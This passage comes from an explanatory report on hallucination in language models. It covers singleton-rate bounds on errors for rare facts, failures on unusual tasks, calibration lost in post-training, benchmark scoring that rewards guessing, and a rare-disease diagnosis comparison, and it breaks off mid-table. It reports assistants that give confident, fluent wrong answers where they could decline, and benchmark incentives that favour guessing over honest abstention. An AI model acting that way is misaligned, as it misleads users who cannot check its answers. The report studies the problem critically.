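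A single birthday that the model has never seen shows how tight the bound can be. One date is valid and the other 364 are wrong. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is right about all the wrong dates but not about the valid one, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

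The bound is informative only if δ is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Training penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the model generated statements above the cut-off too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the penalty, so training pushes the model to make that correction.

### Facts that appear exactly once

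Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which counts the items that appear exactly once. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we hide one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the birthday appears nowhere else, so about 20% of new statements should concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A model that writes about birthdays as often as its source does will get 364 in 365 of these wrong, for an overall error rate of 0.2 × 364/365, or about 20%.

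This estimate assumes that the model remembers every birthday it has seen, including the 200 mentioned only once. Those 200 are used to estimate how many other people are missing from the text. If the model also forgets some of the 200, its error rate will be higher.

The formal result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr (the singleton rate) is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with √N allows for an unlucky sample. At N = 1,000 that term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the example above, which only illustrates the reasoning. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%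 when δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method can get very close to the singleton rate, so the guarantee can't be made much stronger.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple models, which choose each item in a list based on the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false statements can be lower than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

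They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced false statements by roughly 40% in one model, T5-Small. Two versions of GPT-2 improved by only 8 to 10%, and only when the repetition came early. The repetition made the models overconfident about the repeated examples, so they generated those examples more often in place of uncertain guesses. The models became more truthful by becoming less well calibrated, which the inequality allows.

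### What the argument leaves open

The theorem covers facts with no pattern, where every possible answer is equally likely until the model is trained on the right one. Birthdays fit this well, but birthplaces fit less well because a surname or a language can narrow the choice. The theorem also assumes that users ask about each subject in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate than the bound gives, and errors in the training text would raise the rate further.

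This theory counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, and the training text may include it. A model that always gave this answer would make no errors, but it would match the training text poorly, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be useless for most requests, but it would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle make a language model say "I don't know" more often, though the usual tests reward guessing.

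*Innovation* (2026) extends the theory to some cases where an earlier version of the bound gives no guarantee, but its own guarantee is weaker. None of these results determines the error rate of a finished product, which may decline to answer, reason before answering, or look up facts.

### Unusual tasks and improbable answers

Language models can fail at rare tasks as well as rare facts, even when a rule that works on common cases would also work on the rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. All 25 shifts follow the same rule, but web text mostly uses shifts of 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (which online forums use to hide text). GPT-4 decoded these three fairly well and almost never decoded any other. The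 same pattern appeared in other tasks.

| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Convert a number | Celsius to Fahrenheit | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |

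Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Reversing an order is therefore not hard in itself.

The probability of the answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes were often fluent, which made them hard to notice without checking the cipher. One message, encoded with a shift of 12, read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

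In the follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. It closed most of the gap between common and rare tasks, scoring 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. But the gap returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i". On ciphers, accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes needed far more steps for the rare version of a task.

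Kalai and colleagues describe a similar improvement in counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while its reasoning counterpart R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Explicit instructions can also help. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), generated step-by-step prompts for shift ciphers improved accuracy most on the less common shifts. Models can work out a letter count from what they already have, but reasoning can't produce a stranger's birthday that they have never seen.

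### How much frequency still matters

The strongest recent models have stored far more rare facts than BLOOM had. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing item. To check recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and from both directions (which band played first at a certain club, and where that band first played).

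Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning raised recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones, which narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Many errors on rare facts therefore occur because the model fails to recall information it has stored, which the birthday argument doesn't cover. These facts are only relatively rare, however, since even a seldom-read Wikipedia page is better documented than a birthday that appears only in one obituary.

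*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the obituary case by looking for entities that appeared exactly once in the public training text of the OLMo 2 models. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity scored 84% on these rare facts, while the models' own outputs scored 54%. The two scores come from different kinds of test, so the gap doesn't show exactly how many facts the models stored but didn't output, but it is in the same direction as the Gemini result.

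The effect is clearer in longer answers. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked three language models to write about a total of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 74 to 88% of GPT-5's claims about the most popular subjects and 50 to 63% of its claims about the rarest. For Llama 3, a much smaller model, the share fell from 58% to 25% on rivers.

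Readers would see little sign of this difference in GPT-5's answers, which contained about 30 claims on a famous river and 27 on an obscure one. Half of the claims about the obscure river had no support. Some unsupported claims may be true, because short Wikipedia pages leave a lot out. When the researchers added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, the gap for rivers shrank from 24 points to 13. GPT-5 may also guess less often than Llama about rare rivers, since it stated a length for 420 of them and Llama for 496.

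Rarity doesn't always make a model's statements less accurate. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's statements that are right, and recall, the share of known facts it produces. GPT-5.4 had lower recall on the least popular entities than on the most popular (34% versus 47%), but higher precision (69% versus 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures when entities were more popular. A model can apparently stay precise on rare subjects if it says less about them, but completeness remains a problem. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the best models gave every verified answer for only about half of the long-tail facts tested, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for 5.48% on average.

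Asking a model to check its own answers may not reveal which ones to distrust. Ye and colleagues had OLMo 2 do this. The largest version judged 80 to 84% of its answers correctly when the questions covered material from its training text, and 53 to 55% when they covered later events. But it had answered 80 to 83% of the questions on its training text correctly, so approving every answer would have scored about as well on those. The questions on later events were also unusually hard, because the researchers had removed any that one of the models could answer without seeing answer choices.

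### Looking facts up

A search tool lets the model read a fact instead of recalling it. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo, a family of open models. When they supplied the right Wikipedia paragraph, accuracy rose by a large amount, especially for rare facts. The usual pattern also reversed, and the models did better on questions that had fewer relevant documents. When a standard keyword search chose three paragraphs instead, the models improved at every level of rarity and no longer had low accuracy on rare facts. Accuracy still depended somewhat on how common a fact was, because the search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for a rare one.

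Developers now rely on search to supply rare facts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, found that a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. The comparison combines results from all the questions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was on rare facts. That model's developers still want it to store broad knowledge, because this knowledge helps it write good search queries and combine several facts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests search with questions about obscure entities because models often haven't stored enough about them to answer unaided.

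Search can fail on the rarest subjects because there is nothing to find or because it returns the wrong thing. Braslavski and colleagues counted 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, but only 40,914 had an English Wikipedia page. The names of rare subjects are also more ambiguous. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a model that retrieves the wrong river's page may give a false answer backed by a reliable source. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing reliable, the usual scoring still rewards a model for guessing rather than abstaining.

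### Would more training text solve the problem?

A larger collection of text repeats some facts that a smaller one mentioned only once, but it also adds new ones. Suppose that as a collection of birthday statements grows, n statements cover n^0.8 different people. When the collection is large, about four-fifths of those people appear exactly once.

| Birthday statements | Different people | People mentioned once | Singleton rate |
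|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 251 | 201 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,585 | 1,268 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 63,096 | 50,477 | 5% |

Training on a thousand times as much text cuts the singleton rate to a quarter, and the minimum error rate falls with it. But the number of people mentioned only once grows about 250-fold, and the model is as likely as before to give a wrong date for anyone still missing from the text. Average accuracy therefore improves much more than accuracy for a user who asks about one of those people.

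Real training text also mentions a few entities often and many rarely. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a training text of 3.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in which about 993,000 entities have a single hyperlink and only 13,000 have more than 1,000. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo 2's training text and found that even countries follow this pattern, with a few, such as the United States and France, appearing very often and most appearing far less.

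Adding training text from different sources may not help much, because the sources tend to have little on the same subjects. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that the numbers of documents relevant to each question were highly correlated between collections, at 0.87 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. They also estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. That now looks too pessimistic, given how many rare Wikipedia facts Gemini 3 Pro has stored and can recall with reasoning. Larger models and training sets have closed much of the gap on rare facts that Wikipedia covers, and the remaining gap is increasingly in recalling stored facts and in facts that are rarer still.

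Developers could instead teach rare facts during fine-tuning. However, the AliceAI report cites earlier work which found that models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and that intensive training on new facts could make them hallucinate more often.

Removing facts that appear only once in the training text would lower the singleton rate, but it could also make a model less able to make discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' training. Models trained on data with more single-appearance facts made more correct discoveries. In these fields a model can make reasonable conjectures about things it hasn't seen, whereas it can only guess at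 an unseen birthday. Going beyond the training text produces both discoveries and falsehoods, and if half of the conjectures a model draws on are true, it should produce about one falsehood for every discovery.

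## Chat assistants that answer when they should decline

A chat assistant that invents an answer instead of saying "I don't know" gives its user no reason to look elsewhere. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for more context.

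### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

Early language models often failed to answer at all. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined what replaced those failures as models improved. The study tested 32 models released from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve versions of BLOOM. These models are now several generations old, and the study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques.

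The five sets of questions required models to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and rework text such as a conference schedule. The researchers phrased every question in 15 natural ways and collected about 4.2 million responses. A program sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant category covered refusals, excuses and output that didn't amount to an answer.

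Researchers asked people to estimate how likely an average person was to fail sample questions, then used the estimates to place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. The city questions are most like the rare facts in the previous section, because their difficulty depended on how little known the city was. A question about cities near Toronto rated about 92, and one about cities near Akil rated 99.9.

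Newer models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because avoidance fell by more than accuracy rose. In the GPT family, avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, and almost disappeared with GPT-4. It also fell in the LLaMA models, but by less. Avoidance rose little, if at all, as questions got harder, so a refusal was a poor guide to which questions a model was likely to get wrong.

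Users couldn't rely on the models for easy questions either. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

A second survey tested whether people would catch the mistakes. Participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, including on questions that people recognise as hard. The risk that a model would make an error and a person would miss it was low only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Someone who asks about an obscure city usually can't check the answer without looking it up.

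### Separating size from post-training

The newer models were both larger and more heavily post-trained, so the overall trend doesn't show which change was responsible. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models each came in two versions with the same pretraining, one with post-training and one without. The post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers.

Size had an effect of its own. Among models without post-training, larger ones gave more correct answers and also considerably more wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues tracked this with the share of a model's failures that take the form of an answer:

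wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + avoidant answers)

In the study, the share of failures that were wrong answers rather than avoided questions increased strongly with the computing used in training. Suppose a small model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and avoids 50, while a larger one gets 40 right, gets 50 wrong and avoids 10. The larger model is twice as accurate, but wrong answers make up 83% of its failures, compared with 38% for the small model.

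The result is less damning than it sounds, because models without post-training usually avoided questions by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, not by being cautious. Post-training replaced some of this text with explicit statements that the model didn't know, which is an improvement, but not often enough to stop avoidance from falling overall. Still, users can see at once that a garbled reply has failed, and they lose that warning when the model gives a fluent wrong answer instead. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused part of the change by penalising answers that hedge or look uncertain.

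### Why a base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy

An assistant that seldom declines can still be safe to use if it is well calibrated, and base models are well calibrated surprisingly often. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by asking a model the same question many times and grouping answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. If 70% of the answers fall into the largest group, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence was reliably close to their accuracy.

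Nobody trains base models to do this, but the pretraining penalty described in the previous section encourages it. That penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Take a group of questions with two possible answers each, and suppose the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is

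−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the penalty to about 0.673. Training should produce this change if it is easy to learn.

The change is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, roughly how often it would give each possible answer. It doesn't have to predict which answer is right. This is often possible for a short answer, but when a model reasons step by step, its final answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that step-by-step reasoning would make even base models poorly calibrated, and their experiments confirmed this. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no easy improvement of a certain kind remains, but they conjecture, rather than prove, that pretraining finds these easy improvements.

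Reinforcement learning removes the pressure towards calibration because it scores whole answers, not the probabilities behind them. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and these are also the chances that each is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving the first answer would raise the average to 0.60, so training pushes the model towards doing that. The model becomes more accurate but also much more overconfident. Its confidence in the first answer, measured by asking the same question repeatedly, rises to 100%, while the chance that the answer is right stays at 60%.

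People's ratings can add to the problem. Reward models learn from these ratings and then score answers during training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work in which some reward models gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not the responses were correct.

### Calibration before and after post-training

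Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in six pairs of open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested the post-trained models in their normal chat format and took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four options. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
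|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 points | 24.2 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but less well calibrated. The training added 13.1 points of calibration error on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. In all three families, the larger model had the smaller error, so greater size seems to reduce the problem.

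The chat format matters because models report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. The researchers showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Presenting the assistant's answer back to it as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining, and an operator can do the same.

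Most people never see a model's internal probabilities and have to go by what it writes. In these tests, the percentages models stated in words were even less reliable than their internal probabilities. For Qwen3 30B, the calibration error of stated percentages rose from 40 points before post-training to 68 after. The test is harsh because the model had to rate all four options and three were always wrong, but a well-calibrated model would have given the wrong options low ratings.

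Anyone with a copy of the base model can still use its better confidence estimates. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the post-trained model write the answer, then measured confidence as the average probability that the base model gave to the same words. On trivia questions, this cut the calibration error from 17.3 points to 3.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.2 to 2.7 for Olmo 2 7B. On Natural Questions, a harder set, Llama's error fell by a smaller proportion, from 45.3 points to 24.6. Base models therefore give better confidence estimates than their post-trained versions, but they can still be badly overconfident on difficult questions.

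*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses base models to correct models' confidence on questions from medical entrance exams. Without correction, the calibration error was 21 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 50 points for Gemma 3 4B. The method divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by one fixed number, called a temperature, which lowers its confidence without changing its answers. Across twelve models, the average error fell to about 5 points. But because the same number applies to every question, the method can correct confidence on average and still leave a model overconfident about a rare disease that few questions mention.

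### Do errors snowball faster in bigger models?

When an assistant writes several paragraphs, each sentence builds on the ones before it, including any that are false. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that such errors multiply faster in bigger models. The study covers eleven models from three families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and reasoning modes switched off. Each model wrote long factual answers, and another AI model checked the claims by searching the web.

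On one set of prompts, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer. By the end, this rate had risen by a relative 14%, which works out to roughly 72%. The largest Qwen3 model's rate started at 11% and rose by a relative 153%, which works out to roughly 28%. The larger model's answers deteriorated more, but even their endings were much more accurate than the beginnings of the smaller model's answers.

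The same qualification applies to the chance that one error leads to another. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. After an unsupported claim, that chance was 1.08 times as high in the smallest model and 1.71 times as high in one with 8 billion parameters, which implies about 80% and 50%. The increase was smaller in the smallest model partly because a model that is wrong 74% of the time has little room to get worse. Larger models may also begin with the facts they have stored best, which would make later claims less accurate even if early errors didn't cause later ones.

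Chakrabarti tested for a causal effect by running a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer. Where the two models disagreed sharply about the next word, the method lowered the probability of the words on which their disagreement was most unusual, while holding the average disagreement constant. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%. This supports the idea that some later errors come from how a model chooses its words as it writes. The method isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who has the stronger model could use it to write the answer.

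The narrower result for models of 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters concerns the nature of the disagreement. For each possible next word, let δ be the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the stronger model's. The average of δ² then has two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Both parts shrank as the models grew, and larger models were closer to the stronger model on average. But the share due to variance, meaning uneven and occasionally large disagreements, rose from 31% to 49%. That part can't be detected from a model's own uncertainty, because it depends on what a different model would have predicted.

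In four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for those that began a run, and these follow-on errors were nearly four times as common. A detector that uses the model's own uncertainty to warn users therefore works less well on the follow-on errors, which make up most of the total.

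Other evidence suggests that larger models are harder to mislead. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) added a false hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "the correct answer is A" when it was B. They compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families, and the larger one always lost a smaller fraction of its accuracy. All the models scored almost perfectly when the hint was true, so the larger models weren't just ignoring hints. In three of the four families, the larger model was also better at following an instruction to choose a wrong answer.

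These findings can both be right. In the hint experiment, the false statement came from outside the model, which often had the knowledge to reject it. In a long answer, the model produced the false statement itself, perhaps because it lacked the fact. Consistent with this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. A larger model may therefore resist a user's mistake about a rare disease and still elaborate on a mistake it has just made.

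### How grading encourages guessing

Developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores, so how benchmarks score "I don't know" affects which version developers release. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

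p − L × (1 − p)

from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so each penalty corresponds to a level of confidence below which the model should decline. The table applies the formula to a model that is 60% sure.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than | Expected score for guessing at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
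| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses three points on average. But the penalty helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. An assistant that is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will keep guessing and lose an average of three points per answer.

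Kalai and colleagues demonstrated the effect on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. They published each model's average score with no penalty for wrong answers and with a penalty of 1, and the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. The percentages below come from those scores and are accurate to within about a point.

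| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Declined with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. Disagreement between repeated answers is evidently still a useful warning sign after post-training, even though overall calibration is worse. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out, but it raised every model's score when the penalty was 1.

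Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model can then guess freely when there is no penalty and decline when it is unsure and the penalty is high, and the tester doesn't have to decide how cautious a model should be in general. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle what an assistant should do in ordinary use, because people rarely tell it how sure it should be before it answers.

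### Newer models and the 2024 finding

The four models declined more often when the question stated a higher penalty, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, the instructions made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 75%, but fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right. The leading models of late 2025 therefore still showed the overconfidence that Zhou and colleagues described.

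Refusals have disappeared less uniformly. Without being told of any penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the factual questions, while Gemini 3 Pro declined almost none. Models from the same company can differ as much. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question on this test and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini answered slightly fewer correctly but made many fewer errors, because it often abstained. These models all had broad pretraining, so the differences probably depend a lot on choices developers made afterwards.

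But progress hasn't been steady. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience and reports wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to get right, which is essentially the measure Zhou and colleagues used. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy any model had achieved on the test. But nearly nine in ten of its failures were wrong answers rather than refusals. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 57 right answers, 38 wrong ones and 5 refusals.

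Results are much better when a question has no answer and the prompt lets the model say it doesn't know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) gave 57 models the names of 200 invented microbe species each and told them to reply "NA" for any species they didn't know. The models described anywhere from 0.5% to 92% of the invented species as if they were real. GPT-5 replied "NA" to 97.5% of the names and Grok 4 to 96%, while the small Llama 3.2 3B did so for only 8%. But a model didn't have to be large to do well, since the best result, 99.5%, came from GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5.

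GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 44% of the factual questions in Kalai and colleagues' test, so although it declines to describe invented microbes, it doesn't reliably decline on other unfamiliar subjects. An invented name may be easier to reject than a question about a real person whose details the model has only partly stored. The microbe test also can't detect excessive caution, because a model that replied "NA" to everything would have scored 100%. A biologist would also need to know how often the model declines to describe a real species that few papers mention.

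## General language models and a specialist tool at diagnosing rare diseases

A disease is rare if it affects fewer than one person in 2,000. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors have described more than 7,000 such diseases and that patients wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis. A language model may have pretrained on published reports of thousands of cases, while a doctor may see only a few in a career. Hospitals also have specialist diagnostic software that uses no broad pretraining, so researchers can compare pretrained models with a strong alternative.

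### How Exomiser ranks diseases

Diagnostic laboratories and national health services use a program called Exomiser to find the cause of a genetic disease. It normally analyses a patient's genome and symptoms, but it can also use symptoms alone. Someone first translates the doctor's notes into codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary that groups specific symptoms under more general ones. Exomiser then compares these codes with profiles of known diseases, which curators have compiled largely from the medical literature, and ranks the diseases by how well they match.

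Tools of this type give more weight to unusual symptoms. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, set out a formula that nearly all of them use as a component or a baseline:

weight of a symptom = −ln(number of diseases with the symptom ÷ number of all diseases)

Suppose a database has 10,000 diseases. If 2,000 of them cause seizures, a match on seizures is worth −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If only 20 cause absent thumbs, a match on absent thumbs is worth about 6.2. Two different codes can also match through the most specific category that includes both. Absent thumbs and short thumbs are both thumb abnormalities, and if 200 diseases cause thumb abnormalities, the match is worth about 3.9. The tool finds the best match for each of the patient's symptoms and averages the results. The table shows this calculation for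 a patient with seizures and absent thumbs.

| Symptoms in the disease profile | Best match for seizures | Best match for absent thumbs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures, absent thumbs | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Seizures, short thumbs | 1.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Seizures, short stature | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

The full formula also compares in the other direction, from the disease's symptoms to the patient's, and averages the two results. Exomiser adds other evidence, such as animal data.

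The formula doesn't use the number of people who have a disease or the number of documents that mention it, so a profile that a curator wrote from a handful of case reports counts as much as one based on thousands of patients. But a matching tool can't suggest a disease that has no profile. Orphanet, a European database, lists 10,892 rare diseases but has symptom profiles for only 4,281 of them. A second collection, based on a catalogue of genetic diseases called OMIM, is much more complete, with profiles for 8,363 of 8,669 diseases.

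### A comparison on 5,213 patients

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) compared Exomiser with seven language models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. Exomiser received each patient's coded symptoms. The language models received the same information as text, along with the patient's age and sex, and returned a ranked list of diseases.

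| System | Right disease ranked first | In the top three | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, symptoms only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (best language model) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (best medical model) | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Medfound-176B (worst medical model) | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

All three medical models did worse than all four general ones. The models also differed in size and in their developers' resources, so this doesn't show that medical training is harmful. Medfound's developers had fine-tuned a version for diagnosis, but it wasn't available for testing.

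Most of the models date from 2024, including o1-preview, an early version of o1. The format also suited Exomiser, which needs coded symptoms. A language model can read a doctor's full notes, but the collection stores only the codes.

Some of the researchers also had a stake in the result. Exomiser was developed by the Monarch Initiative, a research consortium, and four of them (Damian Smedley, Julius Jacobsen, Melissa Haendel and Peter Robinson) co-wrote a 2015 paper that presented it. To make the comparison fair, the team used a program to score the answers, published every prompt and response, and let the language models name a general disease without specifying the genetic subtype.

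Exomiser also lacked genetic data, its main source of evidence. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,877 solved cases in which Exomiser had that data too and ranked the correct gene first 82.6% of the time.

### Accuracy and rarity

Nguyen and colleagues combined 19 results from 15 studies of language models, covering 39,529 cases. On average, the models ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of cases. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so this average is a poor guide to any particular use. The type of test set seemed to affect the results most.

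| Test set | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Right disease first, best standalone models | Number of diseases | Cases per disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
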